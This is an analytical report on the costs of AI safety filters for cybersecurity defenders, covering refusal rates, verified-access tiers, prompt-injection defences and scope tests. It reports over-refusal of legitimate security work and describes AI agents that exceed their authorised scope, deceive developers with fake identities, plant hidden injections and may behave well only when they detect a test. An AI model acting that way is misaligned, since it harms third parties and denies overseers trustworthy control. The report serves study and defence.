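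ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives some idea of what a rerouted user loses. It divides building an exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5 completed 10.75 steps on average and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5's alignment tax compared with Mythos 5, the unrestricted version, is therefore about 5.2 steps, or nearly half of Mythos 5's score.

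The tax grew to about 7 steps with the next release, because Mythos 5.1 completed up to 12.61 steps while Fable 5.1 still falls back to Opus 4.8. As long as the fallback model stays the same, each improvement in the main model increases this tax. However, ExploitBench covers building exploits, which defenders need mainly to confirm that a flaw is real. The loss on other rerouted security work may be smaller.

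*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review posted on LessWrong, uses a different baseline. It argues that Anthropic would never have given the public unrestricted Mythos, so the real alternative to filtered Fable is Opus for every request. On that comparison, rerouting leaves users almost no worse off, and they gain whenever the filters aren't triggered. This is a fair defence of releasing Fable, but it is less reassuring for a security team, whose work triggers the filters and whose opponents may have better tools than last year.

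### How often filters stop harmless work

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company tuned the safeguards conservatively to ship quickly, and that the security filter covers reconnaissance and movement within a network as well as exploits. But one outside tester found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn request for help with cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

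Developers also have political reasons for caution. In June 2026, Forlini writes, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak that got around Fable's cyber safeguards. A developer can temporarily lose its whole market by missing an attack, but wrongly blocking a legitimate request usually only annoys a customer.

Outside testers ran into Fable 5's filters as soon as they evaluated the model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in a general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. A security specialist could therefore hardly get an answer from the new model, even though a user with varied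 work would rarely notice the filters.

To measure false alarms for Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then checked how many of these each product's filters would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. This is the most relevant kind of evidence because the requests came from real users. However, the result depends on which sessions the language model classified as purely defensive. The hard cases mix attack and defence, and the model might have excluded sessions where a user reproduced a flaw in order to patch it.

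Anthropic modelled these filters on its Constitutional Classifiers, which it first built to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In the 2025 paper that introduced them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues report that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses a cascade, in which a lighter classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. It needs a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that reads whole exchanges, and its refusal rate is 0.05%. The added computation is therefore a small and shrinking part of the alignment tax, and false alarms matter far more to defenders.

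A filter that wrongly blocks few requests overall can still block a large share of one group's requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expects its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", while OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that they may affect security professionals during calibration. If security work made up 2% of requests and all false alarms involved security requests, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.38% of all requests would block 19% of the security requests. Even a rate of 0.05% would block 2.5% of them.

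Agents also risk more false alarms per job, because one job can involve hundreds of requests and each could trigger one. The table shows the chance that an agent finishes 100 harmless steps without a false alarm, assuming each step carries the same independent risk.

| False alarms per step | Chance of 100 steps without one |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95% |
| 0.38% | 68% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 6.7% | 0.1% |

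The last rate is the false-positive rate of Google's selected Gemini probe on harmless security requests. The steps of a real job aren't independent, because once an attack command enters a conversation, the filter checks it again at every later step. Some jobs would therefore run without an alarm, and others would stop almost immediately.

### The "safety penalty" as a security vendor sees it

The "safety penalty" that Bianco describes is mainly lost time. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the job by hand, and in a live incident that time can't be recovered. Bianco thinks the penalty was once worth accepting because hosted models were so much better than open-weight ones. In his view, the newest hosted models have tighter restrictions, while open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders increasingly accept the restrictions without getting better results.

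He proposes "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation should have the final say over what its AI may do. He recommends monitoring how often models refuse and either keeping a fallback model ready or choosing one that won't refuse. He grants that safeguards make sense for ordinary business and can help control agents.

Bianco's employer sells security products, and his essay contains no measurements of its own. He relies on the Scale AI study and the Hugging Face case, and he goes beyond Hugging Face's account when he says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. He also claims that hosted models have lost their lead, but that is a separate question about what attackers and defenders can run, and the answer varies by task. Still, the mechanism he describes is real, and recording refusals, as he advises, would produce the figures missing from both of his examples.

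A refusal rate alone would not show how much refusals slow defenders, because the delay also depends on what the analyst does next. Suppose a team sends 50 requests during an incident and the model refuses six, close to the rate in the competition. If analysts reword each refused request in two minutes, the team loses 12 minutes. If they instead have to analyse a piece of malware by hand for each one, at three hours apiece, it loses 18 hours. If the team already has an open-weight model running, sending it the six requests might take an extra ten minutes each, or an hour in all.

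For a team that prepares this way, most of the burden comes before any incident, in hardware, testing and staff time. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is part of its business. Bianco thinks most organisations lack that expertise. If so, the same filter would hinder a small security team far more than it hindered Hugging Face.

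## Giving verified defenders fewer restrictions

Safeguard filters process only the request, but a developer can also check who sent it. Under verified access, a security team proves its identity, describes its work and accepts monitoring, and the developer gives it a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes, which were quite different at first but have since become similar.

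OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Users with the highest level of access could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs. In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a broader effort to find and fix software flaws, and in August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

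Anthropic at first kept its strongest model, the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, for a chosen group. Through Project Glasswing, it used the model to help clients secure their software. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) presents OpenAI's Daybreak as a competitor. A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, reduced the blocks on Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. In October, Anthropic split that programme into three tiers, added Mythos 5.1 to each and began moving Glasswing members into the top tier.

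### Who gets in and what approval unlocks

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describe the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Main work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
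| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced flaw research, confirming that exploits work, authorised test attacks | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, building detectors, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users |
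| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid account, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A company must supply its registration details, describe its security work and attest that it protects its own accounts, for instance by using multi-factor login and replacing its access keys every week. These demands make sense because attackers have a reason to steal verified accounts. OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September.

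Red Team Access requires more proof. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show a year of business registration, public information about its services and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

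Some organisations may not qualify. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over its access.

Anthropic prohibits some uses at every level of approval, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its safeguards for other fields, such as biology, also stay on. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent under the older single-tier scheme, Anthropic told one customer that the looser restrictions applied only to the uses in the customer's application. It would still block work on command-and-control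 infrastructure, the servers through which an attacker directs hijacked machines.

Monitoring partly replaces the filters. Anthropic retains data from enrolled users by default to look for misuse, and its staff must be able to review automated alerts. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI may limit its permissive models for customers who don't want it to store any data, especially on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request.

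### How much of the tax approval removes

Like the pair before them, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. There are now more than two levels, because Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for each tier of the programme. The same weights therefore have a different alignment tax for a member of the public, an incident responder and a professional penetration tester.

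On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 led the older model that takes over from Fable 5.1 by about 7 of 16 steps. Anthropic can close that gap for a customer by approving an application, so this part of the tax comes from a decision about access rather than from the trained model. However, a hospital's analysts may not regain all of the lost capability, because writing exploits requires Red Team Access and most hospitals would qualify only for Defense Access.

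OpenAI's figures show that approval alone can't remove all of the tax. The company wrote a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login, and counted how often its models would carry them out.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters removed (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 57.3% |
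| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the figure by half a percentage point. The model itself still refused nearly everything, so OpenAI had to train a new version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to reach 95%.

Filters and trained refusals overlap, so removing either one alone may achieve little. Suppose trained refusals alone would stop 98 of 100 requests, and a filter alone would stop 95. Removing only the filter lets two requests through, removing only the refusals lets five through, and removing both lets all 100 through. OpenAI gives no score for GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the public filters, so nobody can tell from OpenAI's scores whether trained refusals account for almost the whole tax.

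The requests also resemble attacks much more than most defensive work does. In one example, the user asks for a program that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Thieves write such programs, and a company's red team (staff who attack it with permission) might want one, but an analyst reading logs would not. Filters probably mattered much more for the incident logs that hosted models refused to analyse for Hugging Face. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Daybreak Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face ran into. OpenAI lists incident response among Blue's uses but reports no completion rate for it.

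Fewer refusals also don't guarantee a better tool. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. It did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI puts down to shorter, less detailed reports. On the harder ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best when each agent had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600. (Infosecurity Magazine says that the cyber model won every test, which OpenAI's own account contradicts.)

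GPT-5.6 Sol won on ExploitBench even though it had refused 98% of the advanced requests. Evidently it will build an exploit in a contained exercise but decline a bare request for something similar. A refusal rate measured on one style of prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a few Daybreak Red customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, including ones that Astra did not refuse. Part of its advantage must therefore come from extra training in security skills. For public users, who don't get a model with that training, only the rest of the gap is an alignment tax.

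OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would stay within its permitted target. It placed a vulnerable service outside that target, and the model left the service alone in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in all runs with them. Defenders want this kind of alignment, since an agent that attacks the wrong system during an authorised test harms a third party. But the results may overstate the model's restraint. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, and new situations could be harder.

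### What defenders with access have found

The best-documented results concern Firefox. Mozilla said in April that Mythos Preview had helped it find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in one release. OpenAI's researchers later used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81, and Mozilla classified all of them as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model had found serious flaws even after several generations of frontier models had helped harden the code. His comment carries more weight than an AI developer's benchmark because Mozilla had to judge the reports and ship the fixes.

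The sequence also suggests that one search with a strong model doesn't find every flaw in a program. Attackers with a newer model could still find flaws that the defenders' older model missed, so defenders need continuing access to recent models.

The figures for public agencies come from OpenAI. The European review of 27 software projects comes from a joint November report by ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and CERT-EU (which protects the EU's own institutions). Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. OpenAI says that the reviewers used several frontier models, including its own through Daybreak, and that the percentage covers all the models together. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how well any one model did. OpenAI also doesn't say how many reported issues the maintainers had yet to assess, and those could include more false alarms.

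ENISA separately used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. CERT Polska, the Polish incident response team, found six in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real devices, while the models sped up the analysis. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented the attacks it had observed. This is a small number of flaws, but CERT Polska followed them from discovery to a working fix, and few of the other reports describe that whole process.

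NATO's communications agency gives core NATO institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and usage has reached 300 billion tokens in a month. OpenAI counts raw tokens, and agents tend to reread earlier material at every step, so the total probably includes a lot of repetition. OpenAI does not report how many flaws NATO has found or attacks it has stopped with the models.

None of these accounts compares restricted and unrestricted versions of one model on the same code. The closest is a comment from Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, who says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete work that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose that quotation for its launch announcement. Atkinson was also comparing a new model with older ones, so better skills, and not only fewer refusals, might explain the difference.

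### The case for restricting access

Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and head of security at the vendor Aisle, thinks restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, but she also presents the case for them in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. The argument is that elite government hackers already have advanced tools, so a capable model matters more to people who lack their expertise, because it gives anyone access to years of knowledge. Restricting it won't stop the most determined attackers, but it can raise costs, reduce the number of people who can exploit a new flaw quickly, and buy time. Baloo compares this with export controls on advanced hardware.

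The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy for Congress, describes one such attacker in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026, someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. But the attacker used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor login. An older model might have been enough for this, so restricting only the strongest models might not have prevented the attack.

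The argument about time is stronger, because finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a project that helps open-source maintainers repair their code. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) gives the state of its public dashboard on 25 October:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings in 68 projects | 1,995 |
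| Patches written | 679 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 466 |
| Findings still waiting for a fix | 1,316 |

Fewer than a quarter of the findings had led to an accepted patch. Not every finding is a serious flaw, and an accepted patch protects nobody until users install it. Patches can also introduce new faults, called regressions. Trail of Bits counted 21 regressions in over 130 merged changes, though none broke a security protection. If everyone had the same tools on the same day, attackers could search this code while most of the repairs were still pending.

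Baloo's main objection is that nobody can separate offensive skills from defensive ones. She cites the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. She would ask whether the total benefit to defence outweighs the advantage to attackers, much as the US government weighs whether to disclose a flaw it discovers or keep it for its own use.

Verified access answers part of this objection because it separates users without having to separate defensive skills from offensive ones. *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises OpenAI's April plan, which made a similar case. The plan argued against confining such models to a limited group of approved partners, a description that fit Project Glasswing at the time, and proposed equipping trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. Anthropic's October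 tiers moved in the same direction. Neither company proposes dropping the checks, so the remaining dispute is about defenders who fail them, wait for them, or pass them and still get refusals.

### Small teams, delays and inconsistent answers

Baloo expects large companies and well-funded agencies to make up for restricted models with staff and money. Small firms and public bodies have less of either, so access to AI matters more to them. A two-person consultancy, for example, might be competent but lack the certificates needed for Red Team Access. Much of the world's software also depends on small groups of maintainers. They can apply for Defense Access as individuals, but Anthropic doesn't offer individuals a higher level of access.

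One of the developers' two replies is to let specialists use the model on behalf of others. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* describes a partner scheme in which security vendors build OpenAI's model into their products, but only the vendors have direct access to it. Cisco, Bianco's employer, is among the companies that signed up to lead the wider initiative. Anthropic allows managed services, in which a vendor's staff do the work and the customer sees only the result. That could suit a small hospital well, but its staff can't question the model themselves during an incident.

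OpenAI also commits $1 billion, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Exame points out that recipients get access to tools, not cash, and that the subsidy lasts six months. The experts GAO consulted list cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems among the obstacles defenders face. Training and support may ease the skills problem, but a team that reorganises its work around subsidised models will have to find the money to keep using them after the subsidy ends.

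Delays do the most harm when a team applies after an attack has started. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks. It says Red Team reviews currently take longer because of high demand. A customer that uses Claude through a cloud provider waits about five more business days for Mythos. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was active for a little over four days. A team in that position would probably have received Defense Access before the attack ended, but not Mythos through its cloud provider.

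Teams can avoid most of this delay by applying early, though some of the rules could still cause problems in an emergency. On Anthropic's developer platform, a company that exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access loses programme access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A manager who adds colleagues during a crisis could therefore cut off the whole team's access. Defense Access, which covers incident response, has no default user limit.

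Researchers who had passed the checks complained in July that the models still behaved unpredictably. The same request could bring a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, says in the report that this matters because a team can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, says that the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models.

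OpenAI's own test supports the complaint. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model available before August, failed to complete 43% of the advanced requests, and OpenAI says researchers had told it about persistent refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber cut that share to 5% for Daybreak Red users. The criticism is now about the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers think its limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Anthropic still warns approved users that permitted work may be refused or blocked while it refines its safeguards.

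Other researchers object to the monitoring. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a company that finds flaws and builds exploits for them, told InternetUA that his colleagues use hosted models mostly for taking programs apart. They do the rest of their work on their own machines to keep control of the material, since an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Fewer refusals would not change his mind. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud storage they control, which may satisfy some of these researchers.

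There is no agreed way to judge whether the tiers are set correctly. GAO reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI, so there is no common scale for Baloo's weighing of benefit against danger. OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own thresholds, largely on their own tests. One of GAO's 16 options for policymakers is for organisations to keep rule-based tools or manual procedures ready for critical security functions, in case an AI system fails or becomes unavailable. This is relevant to verified defenders because a developer can withdraw their access at any time.

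## How aligned models perform when an adversary tries to defeat them

A defender with verified access still has an opponent who wants the model to fail. Most usefulness scores are averages over requests collected before the test. An attacker doesn't have to send typical requests and can keep looking for one the model handles badly.

### Average and worst-case loss

Let L(x) be the chance that a model fails on input x, and P(x) the share of ordinary traffic that x makes up. Let A be the set of inputs an adversary can produce. Then:

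average loss = sum of P(x) · L(x) over ordinary inputs

worst-case loss = largest L(x) among the inputs in A

The frequencies P(x) appear only in the first formula. An input that makes up a thousandth of ordinary traffic hardly affects the average, but it can determine the worst case if an attacker can produce it at will.

In an invented example, an agent sorts security alerts, and its developer trains it further on ordinary ones.

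| Kind of alert | Share of ordinary traffic | Failures before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Unusual | 9.9% | 30% | 10% |
| In a rare file format | 0.1% | 90% | 90% |

The average loss falls from 12.1% to 2.9%, while the worst-case loss stays at 90%. The developer can truthfully report a large improvement, but an attacker who discovers the weakness will use the rare format every time.

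Real attackers seldom know which input a model handles worst, so they have to search for it. Some developers therefore report how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, which is more useful to a defender than the average.

### Robustness and accuracy

Researchers studied this problem in image recognition before language models were in wide use. An attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The usual remedy, adversarial training, adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in a simple setting, resistance to such changes conflicts with accuracy on unaltered inputs. Researchers had already observed similar losses of accuracy in more complex settings. Tsipras and colleagues argue that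 robust classifiers learn different features from ordinary ones.

A hypothetical malware detector shows how making a model robust to attack can lower its ordinary accuracy. One clue, which attackers can't change, identifies malware correctly 90% of the time. Adding dozens of weaker clues raises accuracy to 99%, but an attacker can alter all the weaker ones. A detector that uses every clue may fail almost completely under attack. One that uses only the first clue remains 90% accurate under attack, but is nine percentage points less accurate on ordinary files.

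Later work suggested that the conflict may be partly due to a shortage of data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) examines cases where adversarial training increases ordinary errors even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. With few examples, fitting the altered ones can turn a simple, nearly correct rule into a complicated one that makes errors on other inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as labelled data increased, which suggests that it might vanish with unlimited data.

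Current language models can become harder to jailbreak while also refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. However, Astra is also more capable than Sol, and OpenAI changed everything from its pre-training data to its reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the robustness training, and the general improvement could easily hide a loss of a few points.

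One of the jailbreak tests also favours the newer model, because OpenAI had instructed its automated attackers to write prompts that defeat earlier GPT models. A second test uses attackers that adjust to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. This test comes closer to measuring worst-case loss, and Astra improved on it too, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

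### Instructions planted in logs and malware

A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas in a prompt injection a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, email or file. The model receives both the user's request and this material as text, and it may follow the planted instructions as if they came from the user. An agent asked to summarise a page might then send private files to a stranger.

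AI agents that defend computer systems are unusually exposed to hostile text because attackers write much of what the agents read. A web server's log records the address each visitor requested and the name the visitor's browser supplied, and the visitor controls both. A malware sample is entirely the attacker's work. An office assistant might go months without encountering hostile text, but an agent that investigates intrusions has to read it as part of the job.

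Attackers' agents can plant injections too. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI security, highlights one case in which an agent submitted code with a hidden injection to a software project, then used a second agent that pretended to have reviewed the code.

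OpenAI trains its models against injections with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests of injections in third-party material, average resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures became about eighteen times rarer. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, found a smaller improvement using 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. It estimates that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts per scenario 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol, roughly a threefold reduction.

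The two tests use different attacks and count success differently, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI's test comes from the same GPT-Red programme as Astra's training, which may make it easier for Astra than attacks from outside. I would give Gray Swan's result more weight when estimating how the model will perform against an outside attacker.

Even a low failure rate adds up over many attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the failure rates in OpenAI's test.

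| Failure rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (before) | 44% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.21% (Astra) | 3% | 19% | 88% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that withstands one attack will probably withstand a close copy, so an attacker who just repeats the same attack will succeed less often than the table implies, while one who learns from each failure may succeed more often. A log can hold thousands of entries, and an attacker can put text in many of them with almost no effort.

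### The cost of resisting injections

An agent that follows its user's instructions over an attacker's is aligned in the plainest sense, so any resources used or abilities lost in making it do so belong in the alignment tax. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a defence may require more computing power, changes to the agent's software, a different underlying model or a person to approve actions, and it may leave the agent unable to do some tasks at all.

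*AgentSys* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while an attacker tries to redirect them. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. ProtectAI, a filter designed to detect prompt injections, scored 93.2% for security, but the agent completed only 40.6% of its tasks. With Spotlighting, which marks outside material so the model can distinguish it from instructions, the agent completed 59.9% of its tasks but scored only 64.8% for security.

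Steering, which Li and colleagues used to make answers more truthful, has a similar problem. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses it to suppress injections. When the steering exceeded a certain strength, one Qwen model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by more than 19 percentage points.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies less on the model's judgement. Software around the model tracks where each piece of data came from, and fixed rules limit which actions that data may influence. If the rules are right, rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also reduced success on ordinary tasks the most on four of the five. Progent, which updates its rules while the agent works, reduced ordinary task success by up to 7 percentage points.

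This kind of loss could be worse in security work than in office work. Designs that isolate outside material have trouble with tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read, and an investigation consists largely of such steps. For example, if a log entry indicates that the intruder moved to a second server, the agent should look there next, but the attacker may have written part of that entry. A strict rule would stop the agent from acting on it, and a person would have to approve the next step.

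Better design can recover some of the loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studies systems of several agents and finds that the loss depends on how the agents are connected and which tools each one has. Systems did better when they balanced direct communication between agents with isolation, but this could recover only part of the loss. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that with another design, IPIGuard, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 67.7% of ordinary tasks, using about 14,600 tokens and 14 seconds per task.

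Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an undefended agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and a defended one completes 65. Attacks on the undefended agent succeed 30% of the time, and cleaning up after each success cancels out the value of 500 completed tasks. Attacks on the defended agent never succeed. At one attack per 1,000 tasks, the undefended agent suffers an average of 0.03 successful attacks per 100 tasks. The cleanup cancels out the value of 15 completed tasks, which equals the loss from using the defence. The defence therefore has a positive alignment tax for an office that faces fewer attacks than this, and a large negative tax for a security team that faces one a day.

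### Trusting an agent with more access

The strongest argument for a negative alignment tax in cyber defence is that a security team can give an aligned agent more permissions. The team can let an agent read logs and suggest actions, or it can let the agent isolate machines, change passwords and install patches by itself. Letting the agent act by itself is much faster, but it is sensible only if the agent keeps to the systems and actions that its operator has authorised. If two agents are equally skilled and the team trusts only one to act alone, that agent will resolve more incidents per day. Alignment would then improve the team's results without making the model more skilled.

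Suppose delegation saves an analyst 20 minutes per incident, and an agent that oversteps by shutting down the wrong system causes 40 hours of repair work. Delegation saves time overall if the agent oversteps in fewer than one in 120 incidents, or about 0.8%. As the agent oversteps less often, the team can delegate riskier jobs.

Training agents to stay within scope, like training them to report truthfully, probably helps defenders more than attackers. A criminal has little reason to care if an agent breaks into the wrong company, unless the mistake alerts someone, whereas a hospital whose agent shuts down the wrong server could harm its own patients.

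OpenAI makes a version of this argument to its customers in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, telling them they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It supports this with a test inspired by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted easier targets in the surrounding test system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases (55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, according to the system card), and Astra did so in none.

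This test counts violations. It and the other scope tests in the system card don't measure how many hours the extra trust saves a customer or how many intrusions it helps contain. To measure this directly, researchers could give two security teams the same agent with different permissions, then compare how quickly each team contains an attack and how much damage its agent does.

### GPT-6 Astra in the UK tests

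On 28 September 2026, AISI published a much less favourable result for Astra. AISI had tested the model in a security simulation before its public release, with its cyber classifiers switched off. The researchers wanted to see whether Astra would carry out a supply chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target relies on. The simulation contained such software, but attacking it was outside the model's scope.

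According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and submitted malicious code to open-source projects. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. The table shows AISI's result beside OpenAI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
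| OpenAI: tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: caused an unintended outcome in office work, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra is the safer of the two models in every OpenAI test but the more dangerous in AISI's. GPT-5.5, which is older than both, completed no supply chain attacks.

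Differences in skill may explain part of the reversal. A model must be both willing and able to complete such an attack, and a weaker model may try and fail. The completion rate therefore reflects both willingness and skill, though for a security team, a completed attack does the same damage whatever the mix.

OpenAI's tests were also narrow. The planted-target test used two services in one kind of exercise, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero there doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary. It added more warnings to the system card on 9 September, before AISI published. Transformer, a news site about AI, points out that Astra is very good at noticing when someone is testing it, so it might behave well to pass. AISI says the same problem is the main limitation of its own result. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely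 because it thinks no one will get hurt.

Some of the attacks happened despite clear instructions. After AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Unclear instructions may have mattered more in the earlier incident with real victims. OpenAI says the task prompt in that test listed the networks in scope and several that were out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. Willison thinks agents with internet access and no classifiers were always likely to attack real systems.

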